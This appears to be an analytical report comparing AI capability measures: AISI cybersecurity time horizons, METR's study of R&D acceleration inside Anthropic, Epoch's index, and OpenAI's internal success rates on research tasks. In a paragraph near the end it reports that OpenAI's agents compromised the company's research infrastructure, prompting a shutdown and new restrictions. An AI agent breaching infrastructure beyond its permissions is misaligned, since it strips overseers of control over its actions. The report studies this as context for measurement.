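AISI, the government body behind the 4.2-month calculation, measures its own time horizon for cybersecurity. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, for example by reverse engineering or attacking a web application. Experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert estimates of how long the rest take. It reports the horizon mainly at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

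In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, a figure published in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The November estimate is slower than METR's published trend, while the February one is close to the four-month line. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But AISI fitted both trends to a small number of models, and its estimate nearly halved in three months, so the November figure was not well established.

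Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell from its suite whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. As on TH1.1, such results do not give a firm upper limit on the models' time horizons.

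Without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a fixed limit holds back the newest models most and probably makes the estimated doubling time too long.

AISI also runs longer exercises in which a model with initial access attacks a small simulated company network. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second exercise, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had reported weaker results for an earlier checkpoint of the same model, so ability can change noticeably without a new release, and a trend based on release dates cannot capture that change.

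### METR's study inside Anthropic

Outsiders can test a model only after a company makes it available. To look beyond public tests, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

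According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanation of the method, METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic links its results to Epoch's public data, but the two sets overlap too little for their scores to be directly comparable. The change of pace is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores after a chosen date, divided by the slope of a line fitted to the scores before it.

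On this index, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

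Unreleased models account for part of the increase. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR included three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic put the ratio at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher mainly because of the newer internal models. The newsletter thezvi conceded that the public models alone could support a different explanation, that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

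METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the acceleration that Epoch found. The ratio of 1.9 would therefore be a second speed-up. If a point on Anthropic's index equaled one on Epoch's, a gain of 29 points a year would mean that the time horizon doubles about every two months. METR's measured horizons have grown more slowly. The reported doubling time on TH2 is 3.6 months, or about 17 points a year by the same conversion, and from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra the horizon doubled about every four months. Part of the difference may arise because METR's trend covers a longer period and includes other companies' models, but Anthropic's internal benchmarks may also exaggerate the gain.

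Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark ratio but have to trust METR's judgement on the rest. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team.

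### Catching up and higher spending

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but called this substantially uncertain. It also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. According to Infobae, employees there put their speed-up from AI at as much as 12 times in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, some of its later gains came from catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate. But 1.4 is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

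Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. The table gives the points gained per year between the best model at the start and at the end of each period, with the speed-up over the earliest period in brackets:

| Period | Anthropic's best model | Best model from any company |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 (1.7 times) | 18.0 (1.2 times) |
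| September 2025 to November 2026 | about 24 (1.9 times) | about 21 (1.4 times) |

In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record. Catching up explains about a fifth of the 15.6 points Anthropic gained in between. The November row gives the same ratios as METR's study, but this agreement depends on Fable 5.2's score of 174, which comes from a later edition of the index than the other scores. If that score were 3 points too high, the ratios would be about 1.65 and 1.25.

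Higher spending is another possible explanation for the faster pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have trained Mythos Preview with more computing power than its usual trend would predict. If so, later models would return to a slower pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that AI assistance to researchers was probably not enough to explain Mythos. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is the strongest evidence against the spending explanation, but outsiders cannot check it.

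Spending can also shift from one method to another. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argued that companies were expanding expensive new methods from a very low base, which would speed up progress only temporarily. He also pointed out that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. This is evidence against AI assistance having caused the 2024 change, but it doesn't rule out AI assistance causing a later one.

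A single jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting change of pace. If a fit allows only a change of slope, a jump from one unusually large training run will appear as a steeper trend. Globaia cites the publication Scheme, which found that a one-time jump and a loop in which each gain speeds up the next fit METR's result equally well. If one bigger run was responsible, Scheme estimates the real speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5 times.

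### How independent the measures are

Epoch's index doesn't use human completion times, so METR's time estimates can't have caused its 2024 acceleration. GPT-4's low score on TH1.1, which made METR's own trend steeper, didn't affect Epoch's index either. AISI timed different people on different tasks and found a similar doubling time, 4.7 months compared with METR's 4.2. These results make it unlikely that the faster pace since 2024 is an artifact of METR's task suite.

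The measures still overlap. They test the same few companies' models, so one strong release raises all of them. AISI's exercises resemble the cybersecurity contests that made up most of METR's tasks between one and four hours, and Anthropic's index includes Epoch's data. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

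Developers' training targets are a harder problem because they could raise all these measures without an equal gain elsewhere. The most useful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which covers four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The paper fitted eight growth curves to the early part of each series and scored how well each predicted the following months.

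Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Two separate lines usually fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate. All three measures consist largely of programming or mathematics tasks, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked.

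Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that Epoch says recent training has not focused on. The result is consistent with the idea that progress sped up most where companies train hardest. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the first reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

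## Success on AI companies' own research tasks

Records of ordinary work are a useful check on the benchmarks because the work wasn't designed as a test. OpenAI has reported monthly success rates for its coding agents on research tasks of different lengths. Google released a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. In both, agents were reliable only on tasks far shorter than METR's benchmark implies.

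### How OpenAI judged length and success

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026, covering January to July. An AI agent judged whether researchers' coding agents had succeeded at their assigned tasks. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Its main chart omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

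These choices could bias the results in either direction. Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes may make the success rates too high, because those tasks are probably more open-ended. Errors in the estimated lengths probably make agents look less reliable on short tasks, because some tasks labelled as 15 minutes would take a person an hour or two.

In the September post, OpenAI also counted a task as successful even if a researcher had stepped in to help. Researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition includes human direction, so the announcement does not mean that agents finish such tasks alone.

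In November, OpenAI extended the series to October and revised its method. It said the new rates count tasks that agents complete on their own, which appears stricter than the September count, so the two series cannot safely be joined.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The November post also gave success rates by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI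 claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October.

Anthropic has reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) defines leading as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure is a share of the company's work and doesn't include success rates by task length, so it cannot be converted into a time horizon.

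### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used the OpenAI and Google charts to estimate how far benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward because some researchers' requests may have been ambiguous or impossible, and some failures may have come from faulty tools.

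He then estimated what METR's test would have given, using the rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the tasks there, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long. The curve from *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either that curve or the benchmark trend implied.

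Naam argues that agents handle much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

### Whether the level is lower

The 33-fold gap compares results on real tasks with an extrapolated 80% horizon of nine hours. The longest 80% horizon METR measured on TH1.1 was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger models by October, so the true gap is likely larger than 12-fold, but estimating how much larger requires a conversion rule that often fails for individual models.

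Differences in how fast experts work could explain much of the remaining gap, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers did on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, a 16-minute task there could be an 80-minute to nearly five-hour task on METR's scale. The gap at OpenAI would then shrink from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold, and the gap at Google would shrink to between 2- and 8-fold.

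Naam considered this objection, estimating the difference in speed at up to tenfold and pointing out that the gaps are much larger. But dividing them by ten leaves factors of about 3 and 4, which are smaller than the difference between one year's leading model and the next year's.

The correction relies on METR's factor of 5 to 18, which comes from a small set of issues in one code repository. The factor applies only if OpenAI's classifier estimated how long an experienced insider would take. If it estimated the time for a newcomer, OpenAI's task lengths are already on METR's scale and the full gap remains.

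The 50% horizon gives a second comparison. In this rough calculation, each group of tasks has a single length, the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.83 and 5.66 hours). METR's logistic curve then has to pass through both October success rates:

β × (ln h − ln 2.83) = ln (0.46 / 0.54)

β × (ln h − ln 5.66) = ln (0.35 / 0.65)

The solution is a slope β of 0.66 and a 50% horizon h of about 2.2 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on METR's newest suite is about 40 hours, 18 times as long. Multiplying OpenAI's 2.2 hours by METR's factor of 5 to 18 for expert speed gives 11 to 40 hours, so expert speed alone could explain the gap only if the factor is near 18.

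Scoring accounts for another part, because automatic tests check only the requirements someone wrote into them. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when it judges their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. A colleague who has to use the code also cares whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and solves the problem they actually had. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers made a similar but milder complaint that work that looked finished could still need substantial correction.

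For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers at Princeton and their collaborators gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after trying low-quality or synthetic data. Both stopped with more than half their budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the versions they were judging and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the failures came from poor judgement about what to pursue, which METR's automatic tests barely measure.

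Time horizons are therefore shorter on the companies' own research tasks than on METR's benchmark. After adjusting for how fast experts work, the gap at 80% success may be only a few-fold on the kinds of tasks researchers delegate. It is probably much larger on open-ended research, where neither company has published a comparable success rate.

### Whether growth is slower

Only the growth rate bears directly on the published trend, because a constant gap just delays when models can complete real tasks of a given length. A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, which take nearly three years at the published pace and about 20 months with a four-month doubling time. Naam likewise notes that a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings. His stronger objection to the trend is that the gap is growing.

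Four months is a short time to see this. From June to October, the published trend would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.5, and the four-month line would double it. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which by the five-point rule implies slightly more than a doubling over the same months. An 80% horizon that less than doubled would fall behind the benchmarks but could still be on the published trend.

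The March and October rates are seven months apart, almost exactly one doubling time on METR's published trend. The first row of the table below comes from fitting the logistic curve to both months. The other rows assume that a fixed share of requests was impossible for any agent, for example because the researcher had left out something essential. These are rough calculations from two success rates for each month.

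| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 min to 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| One in ten | 60 min to 3 h | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 min | 9 months |
| One in five | 72 min to 4 h 8 min | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 min | 6 months |

At 50% success, the horizon grew faster than the published trend in every row, and its growth was close to the four-month line in the last two. At 80% success, the result depends almost entirely on how many requests were impossible. Growth was much slower than the published trend if none were impossible, as Naam found, and slightly faster if one in five was.

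The 80% horizon lags in the first row because success rose more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the fitted curve. The curve's slope fell from 1.0 in March to 0.66 in October. Claude Opus 4.5's curve on METR's test was similarly flatter than its predecessor's. Impossible requests matter more as agents improve, because they cap the success rate. If one request in five is impossible, even an agent that completes all the others can't exceed 80%.

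All the 80% values in the table are extrapolations, since they lie far below two hours. The 16 minutes in the first row match Naam's figure partly by coincidence, because his includes an adjustment and this one does not. Success rates can also be compared without a curve. In October, agents succeeded at 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% in March on tasks half as long. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

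That comparison assumes that researchers delegated similar tasks in both months, which they probably didn't. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents kept their November success rates of 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks, while monitoring grew from a fifth of these requests to half. Overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

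Success rates can also understate progress if people respond to a better agent by giving it harder work. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, longer tasks, monitoring and technical help than in January. The amount of delegated work also changed greatly during the months that Naam examined. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher each day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The requests from June and October are therefore unlikely to be comparable.

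OpenAI also changed the agents' working environment in that period. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran training containers. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. In August it confined Astra to more secure environments. Tighter permissions could have made agents fail at tasks they would have completed in June, such as launching a training run, but how often this happened is unclear.

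Expert speed is a poor explanation for slow growth, because a constant factor doesn't change the growth rate. The same is true of whole-work scoring if it lowers the horizon by the same proportion each time. Kwa and colleagues found similar progress on cleaner and messier tasks in 2025, which fits that assumption. But Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check as it did on its benchmarks. METR's comparison of scoring methods also does not settle whether the gap between the methods is shrinking.

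Google's chart can't be used to measure growth until the company publishes a second one. OpenAI could distinguish improvements in its agents from improvements in how its researchers delegate to them by running its newest agents on a fixed sample of the researchers' requests from March, with the same classifier and permissions.
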